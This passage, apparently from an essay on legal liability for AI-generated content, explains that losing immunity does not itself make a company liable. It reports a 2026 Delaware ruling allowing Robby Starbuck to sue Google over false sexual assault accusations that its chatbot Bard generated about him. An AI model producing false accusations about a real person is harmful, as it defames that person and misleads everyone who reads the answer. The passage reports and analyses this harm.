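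Losing immunity doesn't make a company liable. The victim still has to prove an ordinary legal claim, and must first find out about the video. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false sexual assault accusations that its chatbot Bard generated about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Anyone could ask a public chatbot about Starbuck and save the answer, but if a feed generated a video with the same accusations for one stranger, Starbuck might never hear of it.
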